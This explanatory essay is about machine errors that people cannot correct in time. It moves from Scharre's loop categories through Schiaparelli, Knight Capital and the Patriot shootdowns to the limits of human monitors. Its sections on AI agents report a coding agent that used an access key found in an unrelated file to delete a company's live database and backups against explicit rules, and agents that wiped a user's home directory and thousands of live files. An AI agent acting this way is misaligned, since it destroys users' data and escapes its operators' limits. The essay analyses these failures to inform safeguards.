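# Machine errors that people cannot correct in time, and the fear of being mastered by deployed technology

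## What it means for a machine to act without human intervention

An autonomous system is a machine that, once started, performs a task without a person approving each step. Examples include household thermostats, aircraft autopilots and landmines. People often build such machines because a person would be too slow or too far away to do the work, but the same limits often make it hard for a person to step in when the machine makes a mistake.

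The European Space Agency (ESA) lost its Schiaparelli lander in this way on 19 October 2016. The lander needed about six minutes to get from the top of the Martian atmosphere to the surface. Radio signals from Mars took just under ten minutes to reach Earth that day, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli’s descent to Mars in real time* (2016). By the time engineers could hear that the lander had entered the atmosphere, the landing would have been over for almost four minutes, and any command they sent back would take about ten more minutes to arrive.

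Schiaparelli's parachute opened at an altitude of 12 km, as planned. The lander then rotated faster than its designers had expected, and the instrument that measures rotation stayed at its maximum reading for about one second. The navigation software used that reading and got the lander's orientation badly wrong. After adding the radar measurements, it calculated an altitude below ground level. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016), this false altitude led the computer to release the parachute early, fire the braking thrusters and switch on the equipment meant for use on the surface, all while the lander was still about 3.7 km up. The thrusters burned for three seconds instead of thirty, and ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* estimates the impact speed at 540 km/h.

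People draw two different claims from cases like the Schiaparelli crash. One is that errors nobody can correct in time are a distinct class and need their own remedies. The other, which is older and much broader, is that machines, once in use, may escape their makers or come to rule them. Schiaparelli supports the first claim at most, since the lander gained no power over anyone. The two claims are easy to confuse because "out of control" can describe both. The phrase also covers a system that continues past the limits people set for it, and a society that depends on its machines too heavily to switch them off.

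### Three kinds of human control

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, set out the vocabulary that much of this debate uses. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he sorts autonomous systems by what a person can do while the machine works. A thermostat can illustrate all the categories.

In semi-autonomous operation, the thermostat measures the room's temperature, proposes to switch on the heating and waits for someone to press a button. This would be inconvenient, but the thermostat could hardly do much harm. In supervised operation, it switches the heating by itself while the owner, in the room or watching the temperature on a phone, can overrule it. In fully autonomous operation, the owner is away for a week with no link to the house and finds out whether the thermostat worked only after coming home. Military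 writers call the three "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". These arrangements only roughly match official categories, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* complains that people use the various terms for human control interchangeably.

The same hardware and software can fit all three cases, depending on the person's role. That role can change without anyone touching the machine, as when a phone battery dies and a supervised thermostat becomes fully autonomous. Having time to intervene matters as much as having the equipment to do it. Scharre gives the example of a self-driving car with a steering wheel and a brake. The wheel is a real safeguard at low speed with an attentive driver, but at highway speed in dense traffic, with a driver who is looking elsewhere, Scharre calls it "merely the illusion of control". By that standard,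 Schiaparelli was fully autonomous, even though a radio telescope in India followed its signal during the descent.

### Autonomy is not intelligence

An autonomous machine need not be intelligent. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes an autonomous system as a closed loop in which the machine senses something, processes the data and acts, with no further human intervention. A landmine closes that loop with a pressure plate. It has no model of its surroundings and no real decision procedure, yet once a soldier has buried it, no one decides when it explodes or whom it kills. According to the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a weapon can be "unintelligent" in its design and still highly autonomous in its targeting. The opposite combination is just as common. A chess program on a phone beats almost any human player, but it only displays moves.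 *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), makes the general point that autonomous systems need not use AI and AI systems need not be autonomous.

Definitions differ on where autonomy begins. UNIDIR excludes "purely automated" systems, which follow fixed rules with no room for deviation. This would probably exclude landmines. The ICRC sees no clear technical line between automated and autonomous machines and uses one word for both. The ICRC's wider usage is better suited to asking whether people can correct a machine's errors in time, because simple rules don't help a person who cannot intervene.

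Governments have mostly taken the same approach. The US Department of Defense classes a weapon as lethal and autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further input from its operator. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that this definition rests on the operator's role, not the weapon's sophistication. The definition may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days to the directive that contains it, and a review every year after that.

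The United Nations group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons has been drafting a similar formula. Its *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) still counts a weapon as autonomous if a human operator has set the parameters of its targets. A machine can therefore act "without human intervention" even though people design it, give it its criteria and start it, as long as they do not choose the particular target. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* treats that choice as the core of the definition. It also observes that the group has spent two years on whether to add the word "identify" and very little on what "select" means.

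How many autonomous weapons exist depends heavily on the definition. Scharre wrote in 2016 that they "generally do not exist". In 2019 the ICRC cited a survey by a Stockholm peace research institute that had found 49 existing weapon systems that met the ICRC's definition, most of them defences against incoming missiles and similar threats. Almost all ran under real-time human supervision, which may explain much of the difference between the two claims.

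### Prediction and correction

According to Scharre, an operator who doesn't approve each step still has effective control over an autonomous system if they can predict what it will do in the place where it is working, including when it will fail, and can correct it when it does something else. Prediction lets the operator keep the machine out of situations it cannot handle before it starts, and correction is possible only once it is running.

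A thermostat shows what happens when people can't predict what a machine will do, or can't correct it. Suppose its sensor hangs where the winter sun warms the wall, and the owner has never noticed. On a bright, freezing day the heating stays off, which the owner did not predict, and a pipe bursts. Now suppose the sensor is fine but the valve sometimes sticks, and the owner knows to knock it loose. When the owner goes on holiday, they can still predict that the valve might stick, but they can't correct it. Most surprises start because people failed to predict what the machine would do, and they last until someone can correct it.

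According to the ICRC, a supervisor can correct a machine only with continuous awareness of the situation, enough time, and a mechanism for stepping in, such as a radio link or a physical switch. The ICRC adds that the supervisor has to judge when to intervene, which takes some idea of what the system is about to do. This somewhat complicates Scharre's division between predicting a machine and correcting it, because someone who can no longer predict a machine will usually be late in correcting it.

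The ICRC separates reliability, meaning how consistently a system works as intended, from predictability, which it divides into a narrow and a broad sense. A landmine may be very reliable, because it goes off every time something heavy enough steps on it. It is predictable in the narrow sense because everyone knows how it works. In the broad sense it is about as unpredictable as a weapon can be, because whoever lays it does not know who will step on it, or in what year. More engineering would not have helped much, because the mechanism already worked as intended. The ICRC connects this broad unpredictability with the heavy toll on civilians and with the treaty that banned anti-personnel mines in 1997.

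Complex machines are also less predictable in the narrow sense. Most of them behave well in most conditions, so Scharre thinks it is a mistake to call them simply unpredictable. But nobody can test every condition, so nobody knows exactly when they will stop behaving well. To some extent people accept this on purpose. A self-driving car is useful in a city because no one has to work out in advance when it should stop or turn, and a car whose every move its owner could foresee could not do the job.

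### Where the error comes from

Machines can fail to do what people want in several ways, and accounts of accidents tend to confuse them. The simplest is a malfunction, in which something breaks. On 12 October 2007, at the Lohatla training centre in South Africa, eight anti-aircraft guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, firing at ground targets. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it. When its crew resumed firing, it swung all the way to the left and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots along the line in under a second. Nine soldiers died and fifteen were injured, the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, told parliament in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007). A board of inquiry traced the accident to a broken connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reported that ten of the army's 48 guns of this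 type had sheared pins, and that the manufacturer had never told South Africa about a pin failure on a similar gun abroad.

A machine can also carry out a wrong instruction correctly. An alarm clock set to 7 p.m. by mistake will ring at 7 p.m. Schiaparelli's failure was mostly of this kind. When ESA's engineers gave the same false data to a simulation of the control system, the simulation went through the same steps, so the software had run as written. The software evidently had no effective check on whether an altitude below ground made sense.

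A machine can also act against its instructions, though clear examples were hard to find until recently. In 2016 Scharre wrote that autonomous systems "will do precisely what they are programmed to do". That remains true of a thermostat, but it is less helpful for an AI agent, a program built on an AI model that takes actions through software tools over many steps. Users direct an agent in ordinary language, and it can disregard what they wrote while the model runs without any technical fault. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. It had run into a login problem in a test environment, found an access key in an unrelated file and used the key to issue the deletion. The founder, Jer Crane, had given it explicit safety rules, according to Live Science's *'I violated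 every principle I was given'*. The title comes from the text the agent produced when Crane asked for an explanation. That text is poor evidence of why the agent acted, since a model will generate a fluent apology whatever the cause. By its own account the agent had also guessed at what the command would do, so it made an ordinary mistake as well as breaking a rule. Nobody could have stopped the deletion in nine seconds, but the hosting company later restored the data.

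Sorting errors by source helps people prevent them. Inspection finds sheared pins, and better testing might have caught the altitude problem, but neither does much to stop an agent from breaking a rule it has been given. Once an error is under way, its source matters much less. A soldier beside the gun had under a second to react, whether the fault was mechanical or in the software.

### Reliable machines that run amok

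A week after the deaths at Lohatla, before investigators had traced them to a broken pin, The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) asked whether a software glitch was to blame for the "berserker". Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) reported that the army and police inquiries had cleared the software. The crew had also set the gun to manual, so what the press covered as a lurid robot story was a mechanical failure on a gun that was not operating autonomously.

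Scharre thinks most people have two intuitions about autonomous machines. One, which the headline drew on, is that machines slip out of control and do terrible things, as in the Terminator films. The other is that machines are more reliable than people, and there is plenty to support this. Autopilots have made flying safer, and human drivers were killing more than 30,000 people a year in the United States when Scharre wrote. Scharre also finds some basis for the fear of losing control in everyday technology, such as automated telephone lines and badly set alarm clocks.

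Exact repetition can make the same machine both more and less reliable than a person. An alarm clock goes off at the time it was set for, even if someone set it for seven in the evening by mistake. Repetition gives better results than a person can manage as long as conditions stay as the designers expected, but it can give much worse ones when conditions change, a weakness that engineers call brittleness. A good average record is little evidence of how a machine will perform after such a change.

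Suppose a person doing a certain job makes a mistake once in 100 attempts, notices it at once, and does one unit of damage each time. A machine doing the same job makes a mistake once in 10,000 attempts, but nobody catches it until it has done 500 units of damage. The machine is a hundred times more reliable, yet it does five times as much harm on average, 0.05 units per attempt against 0.01. If somebody could stop it after 50 units, the average would fall to 0.005, and the machine would be safer than the person even though it failed as often as before.

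Scharre compares a weapon that acts alone with an equivalent one that waits for approval before each attack. With the same sensor and software, both will make the same first mistake equally often, so if uncorrectable errors form a class of their own, their frequency cannot be what distinguishes them. The two weapons differ in what happens after the mistake, which Scharre describes in terms of damage potential, the harm a failing system can do before a correction takes effect.

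Autonomy adds the risk that a machine can take one action after another with the same fault behind each and no person in between. Speed and irreversibility are not special to autonomous machines. Nobody can recall a bullet, and the crews at Lohatla had no time to react to a gun on its manual setting.

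## Damage done before anyone can step in

In December 1959 the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a lecture in Chicago on the dangers of automation. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), the version of the lecture printed in *Science*, rejected the view, common at the time, that a machine could do only what its makers had put into it, so they could always interfere with it or change its course. Much of the paper's argument is about speed.

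Wiener argues that when a machine is much faster than its operator, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified", even if the machine is no more intelligent. He grants that people may eventually be able to understand anything their machines do, but if understanding takes longer than the task, any criticism comes too late to matter. His example is a driver who sees a wall but may hit it before braking.

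A fast machine can also do damage before its operator knows to stop it, even if the off switch works. People normally act, see the result and adjust, so they need timely information about the result as well as the power to stop the machine. Wiener compares the lack of this information to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound but the patient can't stand up, because the body sends back no signals about its position.

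Wiener advised that where nobody can interfere with a machine in time, people should be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. They must then rely entirely on prediction, and Wiener gave a reason to doubt that they could predict well enough. The draughts programs of his day learned to beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, with tactics that could be quite unforeseen.

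### Putting numbers on the delay

Scharre's idea of damage potential makes it possible to estimate how much a delay costs. Scharre lists what it depends on: how hazardous the task is, how long a correction takes, how fast the machine acts, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. An intercontinental bomber with 40,000 pounds of bombs has far more damage potential than a small drone with a pistol, even if neither has a person in control. Scharre gives no equation, but a simple one can illustrate how most of these factors combine:

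harm = harm per action × the smaller of (actions per second × correction time) and (actions available)

"Actions available" means everything the machine could still do before it runs out of ammunition, fuel, money or files. Suppose a drone carries six missiles, mistakes friendly radars for enemy ones and fires once every ten minutes. If its operators stop it after 30 minutes, it has fired three missiles. If they take two hours, it has already fired all six, and further delay makes no difference.

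Slow correction does little harm if each action is harmless. In 2017 the US Army lost control of a Shadow drone, which flew more than 600 miles before it crashed in a Colorado forest, according to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018). Nobody corrected it, but it was a reconnaissance aircraft and the incident caused no harm.

Correcting an error takes time because someone has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is and decide what to do, and then the command has to take effect. The Apollo 13 astronauts noticed immediately when an oxygen tank exploded, because they heard a bang and felt a jolt. But Scharre writes that they and the controllers on the ground took 17 minutes to find the source of the strange instrument readings. A command to Schiaparelli would have taken about ten minutes just to reach Mars.

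Machines can act much faster when they don't have to move anything. High-frequency traders, who use programs to buy and sell shares faster than any person could, measure their trades in microseconds. *Army of None* points out that a quick blink lasts 100,000 microseconds. Weapons are much slower. Bradford Tousley, an official at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, told the book's author, Paul Scharre, that a hypersonic missile might cover 700 miles in 20 minutes, which in theory gives people time to respond. The exceptions, Tousley said, are cyberspace and electronic warfare, where things can go wrong in milliseconds. Even 20 minutes may leave little time to act, since the Apollo 13 crew and controllers needed 17 minutes just to diagnose their problem.

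### The runaway gun

A machine gun normally stops when the gunner releases the trigger, because a metal part called the sear catches the moving mechanism. A worn sear may fail to catch it, and the gun then keeps firing until its ammunition runs out. Soldiers call this a runaway gun, and *Army of None* uses it as an analogy for an autonomous weapon that fails.

Scharre, a former infantry soldier, was on patrol in north-eastern Afghanistan when he heard about a runaway gun back at the outpost. A soldier had tried to take apart a light machine gun without unloading it. When he removed the pistol grip, the sear came out too, and the gun fired. The recoil reloaded it, so it kept firing. The bullets made a line of holes across the far wall but killed nobody. The gun stopped when someone broke the ammunition belt, which is the only way to stop a runaway gun.

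In a case like this, the first three parts of correction time are very short. A gunner hears the gun firing, knows what has happened and knows the remedy from training. Most of the delay comes from getting hold of the belt and breaking it. In the meantime, the gunner can keep the gun pointed in a safe direction, which doesn't slow the firing but brings the harm per shot close to zero.

The analogy is weaker on aim, because a runaway machine gun sprays bullets wherever it points, while a failing autonomous weapon would aim each shot at something that met its criteria for a target. Scharre concludes that losing control of such a weapon would be far more dangerous than a runaway gun. That is probably right for a weapon with many shots and no person nearby, though the weapon's aim also keeps it from firing at things that don't resemble a target.

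### The same mistake in four weapons

Scharre's comparison of weapons with and without human approval, mentioned earlier, uses four examples that attack enemy radars. Two exist. The HARM is a missile that a crew launches at a known or likely radar. The Harpy is a small aircraft that circles over a wide area until it finds a radar and then crashes into it. The other two are hypothetical drones that could fire several missiles and return. Scharre supposes that all four use the same sensor and software, and that the software starts to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

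| Weapon | Human approval | Time in the air | Wrong targets it could hit before a person can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | A person picks the target before launch | About 4.5 minutes | One |
| Harpy | A person picks only the area | More than 2.5 hours | One for each Harpy already launched |
| Drone that asks for approval | A person approves each strike | Hours | One for each approval |
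| Drone that does not ask | None after launch | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles for |

The Harpy is more dangerous than the HARM, even though each can destroy only one target, because it searches for far longer and over a much wider area and so is more likely to come across something it will mistake for a radar. Its operators can stop launching them after a first mistake, but they may be unable to recall the ones already in the air. If they launched ten before seeing any results, all ten attacks could go wrong.

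Scharre also notes that the people launching these weapons make different decisions. The crew firing a HARM can hold back if they see that a particular radar is in a town, close to civilians, while whoever launches a Harpy can judge only whether attacking radars in the area is acceptable in general. Because a drone can return to base, commanders might send it on patrol before any fighting has begun. A single wrong shot during a tense standoff could start a war, so the harm per action can depend more on its timing than on the size of the warhead.

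The comparison assumes that a person who approves each strike will notice the first mistake and refuse the next strike. People do this less reliably than one might hope, for reasons that have little to do with speed. Still, requiring approval gives operators a chance to refuse before every shot, which they never get with the other drone.

*Army of None* concludes from this that militaries should decide whether to use a machine by considering how much damage a failure could do and whether people could live with it. The book calls the common argument that humans make mistakes too, and that militaries should use machines wherever machines do better, a "red herring". That goes too far as a general rule, since a machine that rarely fails can still do less harm overall than a person. The rule makes more sense where a single failure would be intolerable, such as one that started a war.

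### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The 2012 trading failure at Knight Capital is better documented than any case involving a weapon. It began inside one company, whereas in the flash crash of 2010 the programs of many firms helped drive prices down together. Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

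The failure began in a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. One of its old functions, Power Peg, used a counter to stop once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. If the function were switched on after that, it would keep sending orders no matter how many shares it had already bought or sold.

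In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written rule requiring a check.

On the morning of 1 August, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg. From 212 customer orders, the program made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. The trades covered more than 397 million shares in 154 companies. They left Knight holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had never meant to buy. Knight had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares short, meaning it didn't own them. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $170,000 for every second the fault ran.

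According to the order, Knight could have noticed the fault before trading opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the program and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Unlike Wiener's ataxia patient, who gets no signals, Knight had them for an hour and a half before trading opened.

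When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the trading automatically when the position passed it. Staff took much longer to understand the problem. The account held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where these came from, and the main monitoring tool fell behind under the volume of trades and gave inaccurate reports. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and its technicians looked for the fault while the program kept trading.

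One attempted fix then made things worse. Knight's technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, presumably because it was the most recent change. Power Peg was still on those servers, and new orders now triggered it there too, which increased the rate of damage. The simple formula doesn't account for this, because it assumes that the rate stays the same until somebody stops the damage.

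AI agents can make the same kind of mistake with no person involved. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that an agent, trying to undo an error, mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it.

*Army of None* describes Knight's program as a "runaway" algorithm that nobody could stop because its developers hadn't built in an off switch. But the SEC's order faults Knight for having no automatic stop and no clear guidance on when to disconnect, which suggests that staff could have cut the connection sooner if they had decided to. If they had done so after one minute, Knight might have lost about $10 million, assuming the losses built up evenly. The program's speed explains why Knight lost so much per minute, but not why the program ran for 45 minutes.

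### A database in nine seconds

The deletion at PocketOS, the car rental software company, happened on 24 April 2026. Most of what is known about it comes from an account that the company's founder, Crane, posted the next day. Crane wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and its backups with a single command to Railway, the company that hosted them. Railway's system did not ask for confirmation. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* quotes Crane's complaint that there was not even a "type DELETE to confirm".

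The agent's speed may not have mattered very much, although headlines focused on the nine seconds, because it took only one harmful action. Almost all of the damage came from how much a single command could destroy. An employee who typed the same command by mistake would have done the same harm. The backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, so deleting the volume removed both. Crane blamed arrangements like this more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*.

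Several details come only from Crane, including the nine seconds and the safety rules the agent had been given. Others come from the agent's own written explanation, which The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to treat with skepticism. The deletion itself has better support. According to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, Railway reported that it had recovered the data, and it changed its service so that deletions no longer take effect immediately.

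### Some 48,000 files in 103 seconds

The second case fits the formula much better, though the evidence for it is thinner. In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer has since removed the post, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported it as an allegation. The number of files, the time and the instructions all come from the developer's account. The mechanism, at least, is ordinary, and programmers will recognise it.

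The developer was building software to analyse old data on stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the agent was supposed to copy some files, repair the copies and test them without touching the originals. It had finished ten of eleven repair jobs without trouble. The last job involved rebuilding the test area, which contained 614 Windows folders that were really pointers to the developer's live files. Developpez.com's *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* reports that the agent had written a clean-up script that didn't recognise the pointers, so it followed them and deleted the live files.

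The script deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds, an average of about 468 a second. At that rate, it would have deleted about 2,300 files if someone had stopped it after 5 seconds, and about 14,000 after 30 seconds. The agent told the developer about the damage only after the script had finished. To keep the loss below 1% of the files, someone would have had to stop the script in about one second.

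Even a person watching closely might not have known that anything was wrong. The script deleted about 55,550 files, of which it was supposed to delete only about 7,300. At its average speed, it would have passed 7,300 deletions after about 14 seconds. Quick reflexes would hardly have helped, because someone watching only the count would have had no reason for alarm until then, and by that time about 6,300 live files would have been gone.

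These figures assume that the script worked at a steady pace and that every file mattered equally. The second assumption is certainly wrong, because some of the deleted files belonged to Git, a program that stores earlier versions of a project so that people can restore them. Afterwards Git could still list the names of thousands of files but no longer had their contents. If the script reached those stored versions early, stopping it after 5 seconds might have saved most of the files but not the means of restoring the rest.

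### Slow machines that nobody checks

A slow machine can also do this much damage. A script that deleted one file a minute would get through 48,218 files in about 33 days if nobody looked. Wiener imagined a similarly slow case, in which a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output and its owner goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener thought that trouble could arise whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales, whichever is faster.

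Speed alone is a poor measure of danger because the formula multiplies it by correction time, and a large enough value of either can do the harm. But the slow script's correction time depends mostly on how often people choose to check it. A daily check would catch it after at most 1,440 files, and an hourly check after at most 60. More frequent checks would help little against the fast script, at 468 files a second, because even an attentive person with a hand on the switch needs about a second to react. Much of the damage comes before anyone could respond, so anything that prevents it has to be in place already.

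The bottle factory owner and the staff at Knight are closer to the slow script than to the fast one, because they could have corrected the error much earlier with better information and clearer rules. Saying that the machines were too fast for people, which is easy to do, especially after a large loss, can excuse the people who decided what to monitor.

### When the damage can be undone

A fast error also does less lasting harm if someone can reverse it. At PocketOS, Crane first wrote that three months of reservations were gone. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the company had its data back two days later, after an outage of about 30 hours. The outage was still a serious problem for rental firms, which lost access to customer records and bookings over a weekend.

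A mistake at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, involved no autonomous system but shows how much can depend on backups. On 31 January 2017, an engineer trying to repair a copy of the company's database cleared a directory because he thought leftover files might be blocking the work. He realised something was wrong a second or two later, about as quickly as anyone could, but GitLab still lost the live database. *A Backup You Haven't Restored Is Just a Hypothesis* (Tokar, 2026) describes how the company then found that several of its backup systems were unusable. GitLab recovered using a copy that happened to have been made six hours earlier for a test system.

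## Why a person on watch often fails to stop the error

People often guard against machine errors by having someone watch the machine and step in when it goes wrong. This fails more often than one would expect, even when the person has enough time to act. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing mainly about people who run industrial plants, but the same problems occur with missile batteries and airliners.

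### The work that automation leaves to people

According to Bainbridge, designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can. The operators keep the tasks that the designers could not automate, and they also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Taking over is hard because skills fade without use. Someone who runs a chemical process by hand every day can bring it to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments. A novice overshoots and then overcorrects, so the process swings around its target. An expert who has only watched for a long time may do the same. Knowledge fades too, and Bainbridge compares it to a school subject you passed an exam in and haven't thought about since.

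Operators also lose track of what the process is doing. Those who ran plants by hand would sometimes come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the state of the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a machine doesn't have that time. Usually something has already gone wrong by then, and the process needs unusual handling that takes more than average skill, even though the job has made the operator less skilled.

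Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make operators write down readings, but people can do that without taking the numbers in.

Even an alert operator can't check each decision as it happens, because the company presumably installed the computer to decide faster than a person and take more into account. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". People in this position tend to accept the machine's output without checking it independently, which is known as automation bias. This can be sensible rather than lazy if the machine has been right a thousand times and the operator has no better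 information.

A machine can also hide a developing fault. A controller that compensates for a slow leak keeps the readings normal until it no longer can, and by then the leak may be beyond anyone's control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". She also thought that the most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice, but the US Army took roughly the opposite approach to training for its Patriot missiles.

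### The Tornado

Patriot is a ground-based air defence system. Its radar finds aircraft and missiles, and its computers classify them and can launch interceptors. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years when he wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017). The paper describes two modes. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

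Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, where friendly aircraft fly, and when the Army introduced it in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to handle each interception, so crews switched to automatic. After the war, the Army was confident in the system and reduced the training and experience of its crews. Hawley warned against relying on automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, but it had little effect.

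Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reconstructs what happened.

The Patriot crew never saw an aircraft. MIT Technology Review explains that the system's computers display their classifications as icons on a screen. That night, the icon indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and it was coming straight at them. Their equipment sent a coded signal to check whether the object was friendly and received no reply. With about a minute to decide, the crew fired.

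Several things could have corrected the icon. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have used, and was so broad that a descending Tornado fitted it. The Tornado's identification equipment had passed a check on the ground, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the flight. The most likely cause was a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The airmen did not know they needed to follow the procedures for flying home without the equipment.

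The Patriot battery could send the encrypted identification signal, but it lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly.

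It also found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's path was changing. A minute was long enough to hold fire, but the crew saw nothing on the screen that gave them a reason to, and they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders left the system in automatic mode but ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The system couldn't fire until someone switched a launcher to ready, which was supposed to give people a chance to check the target again.

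According to Hawley, radar interference on 2 April produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor flew towards the false target, switched on its own seeker and found a US Navy F/A-18. The Register (2004) reported that the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk and died instantly.

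Hawley thinks the officer either didn't know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. Psychologists call this a mode error, an action that would be right if the machine were in a different mode. The standby rule had made such an error more likely, because it turned an order to get ready into an order to fire.

Another account places more of the responsibility on an operator. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, in which the system recommended firing and the operator agreed "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". Better controls might prevent the misunderstanding that Hawley describes, but they would do little to stop an operator from approving whatever the system recommends. In both accounts, nobody checked the track against another source before the launch.

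### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, compared what the crews had trained for with what they encountered. Over 30 days, Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The panel counted eight of the nine interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and judged the missile defence a substantial success overall.

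Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in those 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500. That is a very low error rate, but a crew looking at a hostile icon needs to know how likely the target is to be friendly. Of the 11 targets that Patriot engaged, two were friendly, or about 18%. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even rare misclassifications make up a large share of the alarms. In the heavy missile attacks that the Army had prepared for, an alarm would have been much more likely to be real.

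The Board also found that the identification signals had worked very badly, as they had in many exercises before the war. It recommended giving operators more control over what Patriot does.

The official inquiries disagreed about how far to blame individuals, perhaps because the cases differed. US Central Command found no negligence in the Tornado case and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). For the F/A-18, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order, because he had not aborted the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The pilot's father, Dennis White, who had flown combat missions in Vietnam, didn't want anyone punished either,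 according to a newspaper report in the AI Incident Database.

In 2004 the general in charge of air defence training asked Army researchers how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley eventually answered that the Army shouldn't count on crews staying vigilant. He concluded that people are very poor at monitoring a highly automated system and stepping in at the right moment, and that with a poorly trained crew, such a system is fully automatic in practice. Two accidents alone could not establish this, but Hawley also points to later tests of Patriot software, in which crews made similar mistakes when events did not go as planned.

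### How the rules changed

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask for it, so Hawley thinks the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, there were no more missiles to intercept.

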